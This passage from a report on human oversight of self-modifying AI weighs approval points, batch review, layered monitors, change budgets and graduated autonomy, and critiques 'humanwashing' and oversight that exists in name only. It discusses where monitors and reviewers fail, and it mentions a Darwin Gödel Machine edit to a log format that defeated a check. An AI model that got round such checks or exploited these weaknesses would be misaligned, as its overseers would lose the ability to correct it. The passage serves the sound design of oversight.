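The reviewer in the table is also unrealistically good. Doing 40 reviews in an eight-hour day leaves 12 minutes for each. The students in Wen and colleagues' study had ten minutes per program and misjudged 31.3 per cent of them even before the disputed training. If the reviewer missed three in ten faults, the best monitor in the table would lead to 3.9 discoveries a day instead of 5.6.

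Monitors may help reviewers stay alert, because people who keep finding faults have more reason to keep looking for them. A reviewer who checks candidates at random finds one fault every two and a half days, while about one in seven candidates flagged by the best monitor is faulty.

### Arrangements for limited review time

**Approval at set points** reserves the reviewer's time for decisions with serious consequences. Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and user-set limits as reasons to seek a person's approval. Users of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, must confirm actions with real-world effects and actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email. Operator also refuses some risky tasks.

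In an evolutionary search, a natural point to require approval is just before a candidate leaves the sandbox. If the search in the example released two programs a week, one reviewer could spend 20 hours on each. Approval at this point wouldn't prevent harm during testing, and it would work only if approvals stayed rare. Anthropic and Perplexity both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core weakness. Developers have built many approval systems, so they are practical, but this doesn't show how many bad actions they prevent.

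In **batch review**, an agent finishes a logical unit of work before a person checks it all, which makes it easier to see how separate changes fit together. A reviewer of evolved programs could compare a program with its ancestor from ten generations earlier instead of reading ten sets of edits, some of which later edits may have undone. But a faulty program might already have many descendants by the time someone reviews it. Larger batches also take longer to read. At He and colleagues' company, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 as developers used more AI. That study looked at ordinary pull requests, so it doesn't test batch review. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review but don't test it either.

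**Layered monitors** use simple checks for the easy cases and pass the doubtful ones to more capable systems or to people. Sheth and colleagues suggest this approach for open-ended AI. In the worked example, a second monitor could examine the 57.5 flagged candidates. If it kept 90 per cent of the faulty ones and dismissed 80 per cent of the false alarms, about 17 candidates a day would reach the reviewer, including 7.2 faulty ones. The reviewer would find more faults in less than half the time and could use the rest of the day for random checks.

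But the second monitor can't recover the two faults that the first one missed, and it may miss the same kinds of faults. Sheth and colleagues suggest the arrangement as a direction for research and report no test of it. The company in He and colleagues' study is close to a real example because AI reviewers checked most of its code, but the published measures don't show whether those reviewers passed the right cases to people.

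Sheth and colleagues propose **change budgets**, which limit how much successive artifacts may differ. They suggest limiting complexity as well as novelty. An organisation could base the limit on its reviewers' capacity. If its reviewers can read 500 changed lines a day and the search has 20 active lineages, each lineage can change by up to 25 lines a day.

This would let reviewers keep up with the search, but it would also slow the search down and might rule out the large jumps that some discoveries need. Lines of code are also a poor measure of risk. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one change to the format of a log defeated a check. Sheth and colleagues report no test of these budgets.

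**Graduated autonomy** reduces the number of approvals as a system proves reliable, but showing reliability takes many checks. A reviewer who checks 300 randomly chosen actions and finds no faults can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent are faulty. To be as confident that fewer than one in 1,000 are faulty, they would need about 3,000 fault-free checks, which would take 75 days at 40 a day.

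This calculation assumes that the system stays the same. A self-modifying agent becomes a different program with each edit, so its good record comes partly from earlier versions, and a judgement that it is safe can stop being true. Overseers could still allow more autonomy for the parts that don't change, such as a fixed tool that the agent may use.

The evidence on graduated autonomy comes from ordinary use. Anthropic found that experienced users of its agents let more actions through automatically but also interrupted the agents more often. Those users may have learned when to step in, or they may have been using the agents for different work. The finding also doesn't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

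### Authority in name only

All these arrangements assume that the overseer can change what happens. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the phrase "human in the loop" often hides whether the person can. They coined the title by analogy with greenwashing, making a product sound better for the environment than it is. In their view, a company can reassure the public by mentioning a person without explaining what that person sees, when they can intervene or whether their intervention has any effect.

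Wilson and colleagues also argue that the phrase "in the loop" can suggest that a person has control when they have only information. Someone operating a remote-controlled machine is part of a loop, because information flows from the sensors to the person and instructions flow back to the machine. In everyday speech, keeping someone "in the loop" means only keeping them informed. They accept that there is a real loop when a system learns from human feedback, but add that such loops aren't designed for oversight. Interactive evolution fits this description well, since its users can guide a search without overseeing it.

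The law can give companies a reason to say that a person is involved in a system without specifying how. Wilson and colleagues note that a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. They also quote the researcher Ben Green, who warned in 2022 that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. The supposed overseer may then take the blame for a decision they had no realistic chance of changing.

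The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to override them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, consider its approach poorly suited to systems designed to work largely without people. They say the Act is based on the assumption that an AI system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment. That assumption would be especially likely to fail for an open-ended system.

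Wilson and colleagues also cite a survey of over 100 studies in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. The combination also tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, so adding a person to a strong system may make its decisions worse. But the survey measured overall performance, and a reviewer who lowers the average by overturning some correct decisions could still be worth having if they stop one disaster.

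Mitchell and colleagues partly answer Wilson and colleagues, without addressing them directly. They agree that a nominal overseer is no safeguard, but conclude that organisations should give the overseer the time, information and incentives to do the job. Wilson and colleagues also think people and machines can work well together under the right conditions, and they propose surveys and workplace observation to find out how often people override a system.

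The number of overrides alone would be hard to interpret, because a reviewer who approves everything may be supervising an excellent system or may not be looking. The organisation could plant faults to help distinguish these cases. To test the reviewer's authority as well as their attention, it would also have to record whether the system stopped when the reviewer rejected a fault.
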